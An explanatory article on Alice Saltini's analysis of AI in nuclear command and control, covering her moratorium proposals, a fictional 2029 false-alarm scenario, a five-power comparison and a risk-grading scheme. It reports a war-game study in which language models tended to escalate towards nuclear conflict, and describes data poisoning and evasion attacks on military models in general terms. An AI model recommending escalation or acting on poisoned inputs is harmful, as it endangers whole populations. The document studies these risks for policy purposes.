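# Alice Saltini on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control

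## Who Alice Saltini is, and her 2023 call for a moratorium

Alice Saltini is an Italian policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that states use to command their nuclear weapons. She took a master's degree in Russian studies and a certificate in nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, interned at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, and worked as a research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). She then joined the European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European think tank, as research coordinator and later policy fellow, and has also been AI-nuclear policy advisor at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. As of September 2026, the ELN's profile *Alice Saltini* lists her main post as Senior Research Lead at the Rhode Island School of Design (RISD), alongside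 a non-resident position at CNS and a research fellowship at the University of Pisa. (CNS's profile, also titled *Alice Saltini*, is out of date and still lists her at the ELN.) She spoke under the RISD title in February 2026 at *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), an online briefing held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. RISD is an art school, but it also supports research on nuclear decisions. In December 2025 it announced a two-year, $500,000 Carnegie grant to the industrial designer Tom Weis, who will build simulated crises to study how AI and cyber weapons affect those decisions.

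### What the command system does

Saltini writes about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes three functions within NC3. Early warning uses radar, sonar and infrared sensors in space, in the air, on land and at sea to detect a launch, pass on the warning and work out what kind of attack is under way. Communication carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces, and has to keep working under physical and cyber attack. Decision support helps leaders choose, and may include software that processes signals, suggests courses of action or sets out targeting options.

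Computers have done some of this work since the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of missile guidance, targeting and the logistics of launch orders. They also automated some of their early warning, in the hope of giving officials more time to think before retaliating. Both found that the machines were prone to false alarms, so they kept people to check the data and make the decision. They generally thought automatic command acceptable only if an attack had left no one able to judge the situation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American technology for detecting and tracking possible launches as semi-automated.

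The Cold War software was rule-based, meaning it followed rules that engineers had written. A hypothetical rule might be to raise an alarm if a heat source is brighter than a set level and climbs along the path of a missile. Such software handles predictable inputs well but does badly in situations its engineers did not foresee. When it fails, an engineer can look for the rule that caused the failure.

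A deep learning system has no such rule to look for. It consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The network learns to recognize a missile from examples, not from a description written by a programmer. A training procedure runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of errors, until the outputs mostly match the right answers. What the network has learned about missiles is spread across its weights, and the largest models have billions or trillions of them. Saltini's proposal covers networks of this kind and exempts the older software.

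### A false alarm in 2029

She made the proposal in a commentary dated 28 July 2023. (The web version has no date, but the text also appears, with one, in the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2023), a collection for that summer's preparatory meeting of the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT.)

It opens with a scenario set in "Taipei 2029". The US and China are at an impasse in a war over Taiwan, after immense losses on both sides. For four years the US has relied on a deep learning model to detect launches. The model was trained on synthetic data, meaning artificial examples rather than recordings of real events, and has a perfect record on test launches. Then it reports a barrage of JL-3s, Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator assesses the report, but there is no time to verify it by other means,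 and the US launches a counterattack. The report was false, and nobody can determine afterwards why the model made it, though some people blame a routine submarine drill that coincided with unusual weather.

A person is in the loop throughout this story, but that doesn't help. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar argument, that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

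The operator trusts the model because it caught every test launch. That record is good evidence that the system seldom misses a missile, but poor evidence about how often it reports missiles that aren't there, which matters more for accidental war. The rate of false alarms has to be extremely low. Suppose a system makes one judgement a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million judgements. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm roughly every two years, and in peacetime practically all its alarms would be false. Saltini sets her story in a war, when an attack is more likely and the operator has better grounds for believing the screen. But war is also when conditions are likely to differ most from the training data.

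Much of the story would work just as well with a radar from 1980. It needs a false alarm, a warning system with no independent second source, a few minutes to decide, and a government willing to fire before it has confirmation. Deep learning adds a system that people trust because of its spotless record, and whose errors they cannot explain afterward. Saltini's later work suggests a remedy short of a ban for the lack of a second source. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) recommends redundant systems alongside AI, so that the whole keeps functioning when one part fails. Requiring a separate sensor with separate software to confirm any alarm before it counts would probably have prevented the Taipei launch, even with the neural network still in place, but only if the leaders were prepared to wait for the answer.

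### The weaknesses behind the story

In the commentary, Saltini gives four technical reasons for keeping neural networks out of nuclear command and control: opacity, hallucination, a shortage of real training data, and exposure to cyber attack. Opacity, or the "black box" problem, matters because people who cannot trace how a model got from its input to its output cannot check a warning before acting on it or settle responsibility for it afterwards.

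A hallucination is a false output that a model gives with confidence and without support in its training data. In early warning, a model might mistake unfamiliar atmospheric phenomena for missiles, or missiles for a meteor. Saltini adds in her 2025 brief that hallucinations can occur without any malfunction, because the models are statistical and the world doesn't follow the smooth probability distributions they learn.

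She does stretch the word. Her example from computer vision, a model that labels a dog as a cat, is ordinary misclassification, and every detector misclassifies at some rate, including rule-based ones. Engineers can measure that rate and design around it if they have realistic data to test on. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack for warning systems to record, so developers have to rely largely on synthetic data for both training and testing. A model can therefore score perfectly on data that reflects its developers' idea of an attack and still fail on a real one. This looks like the hardest of the commentary's reasons to answer, because a better model would not supply the missing data.

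Misalignment, the risk that AI systems will not act in line with the goals and values people give them, appears later in Saltini's work. The VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), a report of a talk she gave at the Vienna disarmament centre that March, lists it as the last of four challenges. It appears again in Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, and in her 2025 brief, where it replaces scarce data, which she had listed in 2023, as one of the four main weaknesses. The brief illustrates it with a simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which five AI models tended to escalate. One model's justification for a move towards nuclear conflict was "I just want to have peace in the world". Saltini is cautious about this evidence because the researchers tested off-the-shelf models, and she thinks developers could probably train the behaviour away. However,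 it is difficult to predict how a model would then act in a situation unlike its training. The worry applies mainly to decision support, where software recommends what to do, and less to detection, where software can be disastrously wrong about the facts without having a strategy.

All of this dates from between 2023 and early 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (September 2025) described general, agentic tools that plan, reason and carry out complex work on their own. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those and make fewer mistakes on many tasks. But there is still no public evidence that their false-alarm rates are low enough for launch warning, and the data problem makes it hard to see where such evidence would come from.

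Saltini's 2025 brief went too far in claiming that transparency always reduces performance. The claim is reasonable for models that developers keep simple so that people can read them. But mechanistic interpretability, which she also discusses, means examining a trained network's inner workings, and that can leave its performance unchanged, though the resulting explanations are partial. Explainability was still a concern in June 2026 in *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus*, Muhammad Shahzad Akram's account in Global Security Review of an expert webinar. He gave the example of nuclear inspection, where the stakes are lower than in launch warning: if an AI tool flags an event and no one can explain why, the whole safeguards system could lose political legitimacy.

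### The moratorium and its end

In July 2023, Saltini called for a moratorium on integrating neural networks into critical NC3 systems. Ideally, all nine nuclear-armed states would observe it: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Because some of them were reluctant to discuss arms control at all, she asked that at least the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states start talking, beginning at the treaty's own meetings. During the moratorium, they would review how mature the technology was and discuss ethical standards, rules of engagement and ways to verify each other's actions.

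She doesn't define "critical" and later drops the word, so the halt might cover only launch warning and strike advice, or every neural network in NC3. The difference matters to supporters of the technology such as the former US official Chris McGuire. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because, in his view, AI has to be present throughout the system. He notes that the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, worded its 2021 recommendation more narrowly, as a restriction on AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. He would have little objection to a halt confined to strike advice, but would probably object to one that included early warning.

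Saltini is even less clear about when the pause should end. Near the start of the commentary, she wants it to last until the technology is "fully explainable" and its technical limitations are solved. In the middle, she wants it to last until states have explored and mitigated the risks and introduced formal regulations. In the last paragraph, she would accept either a robust set of criteria for deployment or "substantial improvements" in interpretability and reliability.

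These conditions would produce quite different moratoria. Full explainability may never arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article on costs and benefits, treats some of the risks as inherent in machine learning, and if that is right, a pause until the limitations are solved amounts to a permanent ban. "Substantial improvements" is so loose that a government could have announced them within a year or two by citing a few benchmark scores. Because of the "or" in the last paragraph, diplomats could end the pause by agreeing on criteria without any change to the models, or engineers could end it by improving the models without any agreement. Saltini doesn't say who would judge whether the improvements have happened. States are far more likely to sign the loose version, but her argument calls for something close to the strict one, because a somewhat more interpretable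 model could still produce the Taipei alarm.

### The precedent of nuclear testing

She models the pause on the moratorium on nuclear weapons tests that the United States adopted in 1992. By her account, that moratorium allowed the country to re-evaluate its practices, shifted effort towards computer simulation and subcritical tests (which involve no nuclear explosion), and helped bring about American support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

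Some of that carries over. The test moratorium stopped explosions but let weapons research continue. A moratorium on integration could let engineers run a neural network alongside the real warning system, using the same sensor data, without sending its output to commanders. They would learn something about its false alarms, though not about how it would behave in an attack.

A moratorium on AI in NC3 would be harder to verify than one on nuclear testing. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, so a state that breaks a test moratorium risks being caught. A neural network gives off no such signal, and a network on trial might differ from one in service only in where a line of code sends the output. Outsiders don't even know what AI is already in NC3, if any, since Saltini acknowledges in her November 2023 report that modernised systems could include machine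 learning algorithms of unknown types.

She has since more or less conceded this. Saltini and Pan wrote in December 2024 that rigid prescriptions would be "exceedingly difficult to verify with an intangible technology like AI", and in her 2025 brief she admits that there is no simple way to verify even a promise to leave the final say to humans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* also raises the possibility that countries may have no way to check human control of each other's weapons. Without verification, a government could observe the moratorium faithfully and still not be believed. In Akram's account of the webinar, Saltini warned that a state which cannot understand how AI works in an adversary's decision-making may assume the worst and keep its forces on higher alert.

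The sacrifices differ too. The United States stopped nuclear testing after more than a thousand tests and could use simulation instead. States that gave up neural networks in NC3 would forgo benefits they had not yet had, and might well overestimate them.

Saltini addressed the objection that a pause would hold back a technology that promises an edge over adversaries. She replied that states are already adopting AI for military functions increasingly fast because of this perceived edge, and risk deploying it before they have considered what it may do. She argued that a moratorium would let progress continue in the way that least damages security. She was right about the speed. The Institute for Security and Technology lists Israel's Gospel system, which turns battlefield data into tactical recommendations, and Ukrainian uses of AI in intelligence analysis and reconnaissance. But a government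 can agree with her and still refuse to stop first, because it can't see whether its rival has stopped.

The technical half of her commentary contains a better answer. If neural networks raise false alarms that nobody can check in time, a warning system built on them endangers the state that owns it. That state has a reason to leave them out whatever its rivals do, so a moratorium would depend little on verification. The argument holds only as long as governments believe the models are unreliable, and it is weak where a mistake would do little harm, as in choosing the best path for a routine message. By November 2023 Saltini had narrowed the proposed moratorium to high-risk models.

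## Her November 2023 report: five nuclear powers compared and a scheme for grading risk

To halt only high-risk models, governments need a way to tell them from the rest. Saltini offers one in her report of 13 November 2023, after comparing what the P5 want from AI in their nuclear systems. The P5 are the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The report came out of an ELN project that the US State Department's arms control bureau helped fund.

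### Sources and workshops

The ELN commissioned reviews of the published literature on four of the states. Su and Yuan (2023) used Chinese-language publications and official statements for *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Ifri's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, by Héloïse Fayet, draws on official strategies and speeches, scholars' studies and articles by military officers. Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) relies on military journals for early warning and command, and on international relations journals for arms control. Few authors write for both sets of journals. Saltini covered Britain herself in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), where she used Ministry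 of Defence documents alongside the work of independent experts. The ELN commissioned no review for the US, so she used open-source documents.

The authors presented their findings at a first workshop. Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies attended a second, with experts from all five states. They discussed recommendations and took part in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

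### What the five have in common

Saltini finds that all five states see value in AI for early warning, surveillance, decision support and resilient communications, but reject full automation of nuclear decisions. Each also recognises that operators might put too much trust in wrong or poisoned data from an AI system, and each fears that a rival will get advanced AI into its forces first.

How firmly she can say this varies a good deal by state. For each possible use of AI, she separates interest in official documents from interest among outside experts:

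| Use of AI | US | UK | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Both | Experts | Both | Both | Experts |
| Surveillance and reconnaissance | Both | Both | Both | Experts | Experts |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Official | Both | Experts |
| Targeting and delivery | Both | Both | Both | Both | Experts |
| Secure communication | Both | Experts | Official | Experts | Experts |

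Nine of the 25 entries rely only on experts, including all five for Russia. According to the VCDNP, Shakirov said at the March 2024 panel on the report that Russia had no formal document on how it should or would use AI for military purposes.

The official entries contain less evidence about AI in nuclear systems than they appear to. In Saltini's summaries, the Chinese documents on early warning stress the need to improve it, and the American ones call for better warning and attack assessment, but neither summary mentions AI. The British documents are about defence in general and draw no explicit link between AI and nuclear weapons. In 2023 most of these governments had not said they wanted AI in their nuclear systems, though it is reasonable to guess that a government will want some if it is modernising those systems and wants AI across its armed forces.

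Fayet told the same panel that French think tanks agreed France should not put AI into its NC3, and that French officials thought the technology was too new to judge. This is hard to reconcile with Saltini's conclusion that all five nuclear powers see AI as an "invaluable analytical tool" for supporting decisions.

The finding that all five countries reject full automation also rests on inference, especially for China and Russia. Su and Yuan list autonomous nuclear weapons systems among China's military interests in AI. This need not contradict the finding, since a person could order the launch of a missile that then steers itself, but it does allow a lot of automation after the order.

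### Where they part

The five powers agree on keeping a human in the loop, but Saltini thinks it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it. The United States holds that a human operator makes the final decision, however far automation advances. Britain promises that people will have political control of its nuclear weapons, and France promises that humans will always play a role. In official documents, China called for human control over weapons but did not mention nuclear ones. Chinese scholars, policy experts and some military officers said that people should keep the final authority over nuclear use, and Beijing made a public commitment to this a year later. In Russia's case, the extent of human control was still debated.

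These formulas don't specify where in the process the person acts. An officer might check every alarm, a president might authorise every launch, or a leader might switch on an automatic system in a crisis and leave the rest to it. Even the last arrangement could be described as having a human in the loop. The Soviet Union built something close to it, known as Perimetr. Austin Long of MIT writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that once someone had activated Perimetr and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership.

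Long attributes Perimetr to the Soviet Union's lack of a clear line of succession and of trust between civilians and the military, which made its leaders unwilling to delegate launch authority to commanders. Saltini draws no link this direct between civil-military relations and automation, and mainly discusses where the technology comes from. The US and China both depend on commercial AI companies, but China has a policy of "military-civil fusion" that merges civilian innovation with military use. Russia funds military AI through the state, and sanctions and the loss of skilled people have weakened its commercial sector. These differences affect how good a state's models will be, but they are little evidence of whether its leader would let one launch missiles.

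Saltini gives a lot of space to nuclear doctrine, but it explains less about what states want from AI than she suggests. China has a policy of no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. She expects such a state to want AI for early warning, rapid response and accurate delivery of a counterattack. The other four powers do not rule out using nuclear weapons first, and she expects them to want AI for early warning and rapid decision support. She therefore expects states with either doctrine to want early warning and speed. She also reports suspicions that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing back when an attack is detected, before the missiles land. That change would further reduce the difference between China and the others.

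A more useful contrast in her material is how each state's forces would survive an attack. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so its leaders could wait out a doubtful alarm and still retaliate. They need a secure link to the submarine more than a faster warning. France has planned to operate without AI in extreme situations. Russia treats an attack on its NC3 as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and wants to keep contact with remote regions after an attack. A government that fears losing its weapons or command links in a first strike has the most reason to act on a quick, unreliable warning.

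The states also differ in what they publish, which affects every other comparison. Most of the literature is about the US, which released a directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023. The British defence ministry is fairly open about its planning but says almost nothing about AI in nuclear strategy. France's nuclear debate is so conservative that talk of AI can seem like a departure from settled policy. Analysts piece together China's and Russia's approaches from officials' remarks, doctrine and defence industry news.

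Saltini's finding that the US, Britain and France have been more vocal about ethics therefore partly reflects their greater openness. An advisory board to the Pentagon recommended ethical principles for military AI, and Britain's defence ministry published its own. Russian writers emphasise ethics much less. China officially stresses peaceful uses of AI while rapidly modernising its forces. Britain predicts in its AI strategy that adversaries will use the technology in ways it would consider unethical, and French officials worry more about other states' over-reliance on AI than about their own use of it. Each government seems to trust its own conduct most. These statements don't show what software any of the governments runs.

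### The exercises

The tabletop exercises began from the belief that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Saltini reports five observations from them:

- **Information overload.** AI added more data to the decision, and many participants went back to traditional systems, both for early warning and for analysing data.
- **Confirmation bias.** Participants trusted AI advice more when it fitted what they already believed. Someone leaning towards aggression would find an aggressive suggestion easier to accept, and someone reluctant to escalate would tend to dismiss it.
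- **Automation bias.** Some people, notably the younger ones, were inclined to trust the AI's output. Saltini suggests that familiarity with technology may explain the difference.
- **Understanding and oversight.** It often became possible to judge whether an AI system had been reliable only after the crisis was over. Participants wanted to know the logic behind its outputs, and Saltini adds that strong human supervision could increase trust.
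- **Independent verification.** Participants wanted separate early warning systems that did not depend on the same AI data sources.

She does not say how many people took part, which limits what anyone can conclude. Many participants went back to the old systems and some trusted the new ones too readily. These opposite problems need different remedies, and without counts readers cannot tell which was more common. The age difference might come from a handful of junior participants, and younger experts are also likely to have less rank and experience. She also reports no comparison group that played the same crisis with only human advisers. Leaders have always liked advisers who agree with them, so the confirmation bias may have nothing to do with AI. A study could easily test this by giving two groups identical advice and telling only one of them that it came from a machine.

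Still, if the confirmation bias is real, it weakens human control, because a leader who accepts a machine's advice because it matches his own view isn't checking it. In a war like the one in the Taipei scenario, a false alarm would match what officers already feared. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) says he thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", well before anyone considers a launch. If software has already formed a commander's picture of a crisis, agreement from another program may not be independent confirmation. The participants' wish for separate data sources therefore seems sensible, whatever the sample size.

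### The grading scheme

Saltini grades the technology and the use to which a state puts it. Her technological risks have five headings:

- **Transparency:** how well people can understand the way a model reaches a conclusion.
- **Generalisability:** how well it adapts to different tasks, domains or methods.
- **Performance:** how well it does the job, as measured by benchmarks.
- **Scalability:** how far it improves, or at least holds up, with more data and computing power.
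- **Reliability:** how prone it is to hallucination, how vulnerable it is to cyber attack, and how far its behaviour matches human values and stays under human control.

The risks of integrating AI depend on the area of NC3 and the degree of autonomy. Low-impact areas include monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths and training. Sensor data analysis, cyber defence and logistics have moderate impact. Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, detecting preparations for a launch and identifying targets have high impact. Autonomous retaliation is the example of very high impact. Autonomy has three levels: light, where the system automates a single task; semi-autonomous, where people still make the crucial decisions; and full, where the system decides and acts without them.

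A large language model that suggests courses of action to a president during a crisis belongs near the top of any scale of risk. Nobody can fully trace why it recommends a blockade over a strike. It is general, performs well on benchmarks and improves as it gets larger, but no benchmark covers a real nuclear crisis. It can generate false information, an attacker can tamper with its data, and it may recommend escalation for reasons its developers never intended. The use has high impact, and it is semi-autonomous as long as the president really makes the decision.

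A small neural network that picks routes for routine messages is graded very differently. It may be just as opaque, but it does one job, and engineers can measure its performance by sending test messages and counting how many arrive. Hackers could attack it, but its values are hardly a concern. Saltini puts this use in the low-impact group, and the automation is light. But the grade depends on the messages being routine. Long suggests using AI to rebuild communication paths after an attack has cut them, and a failure then could block a launch order or an order to stop. The European Leadership Network's Russian review recommends that states study this kind of dependence between auxiliary and critical functions.

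The scheme handles the Taipei scenario badly because it doesn't list launch detection by name. The nearest entry is sensor data analysis, which has only moderate impact. A human operator assessed the alarm, so the system was semi-autonomous. A government could therefore grade the model that starts Saltini's fictional nuclear war as a middling risk. It could argue equally well that detecting a launch belongs under high impact, alongside identifying preparations for one.

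Some of the technological headings are ambiguous too. Saltini treats generalisability, performance and scalability as sources of risk because larger and more capable models bring new dangers. But a missile detector that performs better raises fewer false alarms, so higher performance should lower its risk grade. She also writes that reliability risks grow in proportion to technological risk, although reliability is one of the technological risks.

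The larger gap is that she gives no scores or weights. Suppose governments rated both technology and impact from 1 to 4. A large language model that routes messages might get 4 for technology and 1 for impact, while a simpler, easier-to-interpret model that suggests courses of action might get 2 and 3. If governments add the ratings, the two models tie at 5. If they multiply them, the model that suggests courses of action is riskier, by 6 to 4. Saltini calls her scheme an initial framework and leaves the scoring to later work. Until then, governments can use it to sort the obvious cases but not to decide where a ban should begin.

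Some people at the 2024 panel objected that risk mapping gives only a snapshot. Saltini replied that the metrics work for future integrations as well as current ones. That answers the worry about new models, but a tool's use can also change. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which software that a military adopts for support comes to be used for riskier decisions without a new review. A grade would have to lapse whenever a tool's function changed.

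### The narrower moratorium

In July 2023 Saltini wanted a halt on neural networks in critical NC3 systems. In November she asked the P5 to keep cutting-edge deep learning models, particularly large language models and other "foundation" models that developers adapt to many tasks, out of the NC3 areas where integrating AI is riskiest. For less risky models, she asked only for a shared position on keeping human control over nuclear decisions.

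All five states already reject autonomous retaliation, so the halt would matter mostly for the high-impact uses: crisis advice, spotting launch preparations and identifying targets. It would not cover low-impact uses such as message routing. That makes it closer to something Chris McGuire, who opposes a total exclusion of AI from NC3, might accept.

She doesn't keep to the narrow version throughout, since in the same passage she calls for keeping these models out of "NC3 systems" without qualification. Her condition for ending the halt also varies. In the report, it lasts until the models are entirely interpretable and their technological risks are solved, but in the online summary she would end it once states have agreed on a comprehensive risk framework.

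### How far the states had gone by 2026

Accounts from 2026 differ on how fast militaries are adopting AI. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into conventional systems and nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp say nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though it is still working on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* adds that militaries absorb AI much more slowly than companies develop it.

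Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a nuclear system. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She points out that many of these uses have appeared in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. A model that analyses intelligence for a conventional war can influence a nuclear decision even if it isn't part of NC3.

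Nearly all the concrete examples are American, and some rank higher on Saltini's scale than the talk of AI taking a back seat suggests. At the low end, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III nuclear missile maintenance data, which is now spread across some 60 disconnected systems. In sensor analysis, Agahi reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. These projects don't establish that a neural network now gives launch warnings.

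Long writes that machine-learning tools help with much of the first processing of satellite images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and that these images are the basis for much American targeting, nuclear and conventional. By Saltini's scheme, this use of AI in target identification is at least close to high-impact, and it is already in service. Long thinks it has caused no risky results so far and may prevent mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He also considers the risk of a false alarm from AI in early warning modest compared with that from today's semi-automated system, but he gives no error rates for either. Agahi is more worried, and cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

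Much less information is available on the other four states. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, found both the US and China opaque about AI's role in NC3, though the US is more open than China.

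## How cyber attack and misread signals could lead to nuclear escalation

A moratorium on neural networks in NC3 would leave the rest of the armed forces free to use them. In the March commentary *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) argues that using them outside NC3 is dangerous too. AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it is kept out of NC3, because conventional forces and intelligence platforms supply some of the information leaders would use to make a nuclear decision.

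*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives examples of equipment used in both conventional and nuclear war. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that can carry either type of warhead. An attack on one of these systems during a conventional war could look like an attack on a country's nuclear forces.

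### Three kinds of attack

Saltini sorts cyber attacks on AI by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes a model give wrong answers. The attacker may poison the training data so that the model learns false patterns, which may lead it to classify friendly forces as hostile. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters the model's input, for instance by changing drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. An attack on confidentiality extracts information about the model or its training data, which may be classified and may also help the attacker find ways to fool the model. An attack on availability disables the system, as ransomware does. Saltini acknowledges that ordinary software is also vulnerable to this last kind of attack.

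Saltini thinks attackers have the advantage because breaking into a model often takes less money and expertise than designing and training one. Making a model more robust also tends to reduce its performance somewhat, and fixing one weakness may make another worse. She therefore expects cyber attacks to appeal to weaker states, such as North Korea, and to non-state groups.

A defence ministry needs to know whether attacking a model costs less than protecting it, and the answer depends on the attack. Evasion can be cheap when the attacker controls the scene in front of the sensor, and armies used decoys and camouflage long before neural networks existed. Poisoning a classified dataset is much harder. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Kunertova (2026) points out that cyber attackers need prior intelligence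 to find the right datasets and processing centres. A small group might be able to fool a drone, but corrupting a national warning network would probably take a major intelligence service.

Saltini says adversaries are probably already working on such attacks, but she names no case of one against a military model. Her evidence about Russia and China concerns their cyber operations in general, including Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

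### From a false picture to a nuclear strike

Saltini's main escalation path starts with an attacker corrupting AI-enabled surveillance that feeds into NC3. The false information reaches leaders, who believe that an attack is imminent and respond. There is evidence for some of these steps. Researchers have repeatedly fooled image-recognition models, the shared systems exist, and Cold War warning systems raised false alarms. But there is no public case in which an attack on an AI model caused a nuclear alarm, so the chain as a whole remains conjecture.

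The commentary also doesn't explain who would want to cause a false alarm. China has good reason to hide its missiles from the United States, but very little reason to make Washington think it has fired them, since China would be the target of the retaliation. A deliberate false alarm makes more sense as the work of a third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight. A false alarm could also be a side effect of an attack with another purpose. SIPRI imagines a state using AI in a sophisticated cyber attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the victim responding as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

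That would be inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but doesn't foresee that it is crossing a rival's threshold. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. Saltini warns of both, and Kunertova's study suggests how a malfunction could produce the same crisis. Complex AI systems can fail without enemy interference, and their operators may be unable to tell a fault from sabotage. A government could then blame a rival for a bug in its own software. Such a mistake seems at least as likely as a successful deception, and better cyber defences would only partly prevent it.

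Cyber deception could also lead to a pre-emptive strike, meaning one launched to forestall an attack that a state believes is coming. In her one sentence on this risk, Saltini writes that deception that indirectly affects NC3 could give the attacker an advantage, "tempting one side to consider pre-emptive strikes". She doesn't say which side. The attacker might see a chance to destroy the forces of an enemy it has blinded, or the victim might discover the intrusion, take it as preparation for an attack and fire while it still can.

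This link is the most speculative. SIPRI supports the claim that a state expecting a nuclear attack may see striking first as its best option, but that doesn't show that finding a hacker in its network would make a state expect one. A government that learns its sensors are giving false readings also has a reason to distrust the next alarm, though it could comfortably wait only if its forces were as safe as Britain's submarines.

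In the last path, an attacker exploits a country's highly networked conventional forces, and the failure spreads from one system to the next. The country can no longer deter a conventional attack, and in an extreme case its leaders consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort. The last step is better supported than the first. According to SIPRI, states that think their conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war, and Kunertova writes that Russia came to rely more on its non-strategic nuclear weapons after its losses in Ukraine. But those losses came from years of fighting, whereas a cyber attack would have to disable much of a country's armed forces at once and keep them disabled long enough for its leaders to give up on repairs. Saltini gives no example of a failure close to this scale. She recommends that forces keep the ability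 to return to manual control, which would make such a failure less likely.

### The countermeasures AI provokes

Her February 2025 brief suggests why states might develop these attacks. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other state responds in kind. If a nuclear power adopts AI, Saltini writes, its rivals may try to match it, look for a different kind of weapon to offset the advantage, or revise their military doctrines. She gives the example of AI that detects enemy movements with unprecedented speed and accuracy, which might lead the enemy to build tools to disrupt or deceive it.

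There is some evidence for this step. P. W. Singer, a political scientist, reports in his AI Frontiers essay on AI and nuclear war that China has used recent war games to practise how to "break intelligence" in battles where each side uses AI to try to deceive the other's. The nuclear consequences are more a matter of inference. SIPRI is concerned that greater autonomy in conventional weapons could threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. A state that feared this might disperse its missiles or keep them on higher alert, and either would make a false alarm more dangerous.

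One of Kunertova's recommendations could make the dilemma worse. She advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity", which means keeping its sensitive AI systems unintelligible to adversaries while holding its own people accountable for them. Secrecy would make the systems harder to attack, but it would encourage NATO's adversaries to assume the worst, as Saltini has warned.

### Language models in war games

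All these paths involve bad information or a broken system. But a language model with accurate information might still recommend escalation while working as designed. Saltini's evidence is the simulation of off-the-shelf models, in which one model's stated aim was "peace in the world".

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight imaginary countries interact for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight countries and chose each country's daily actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action by severity.

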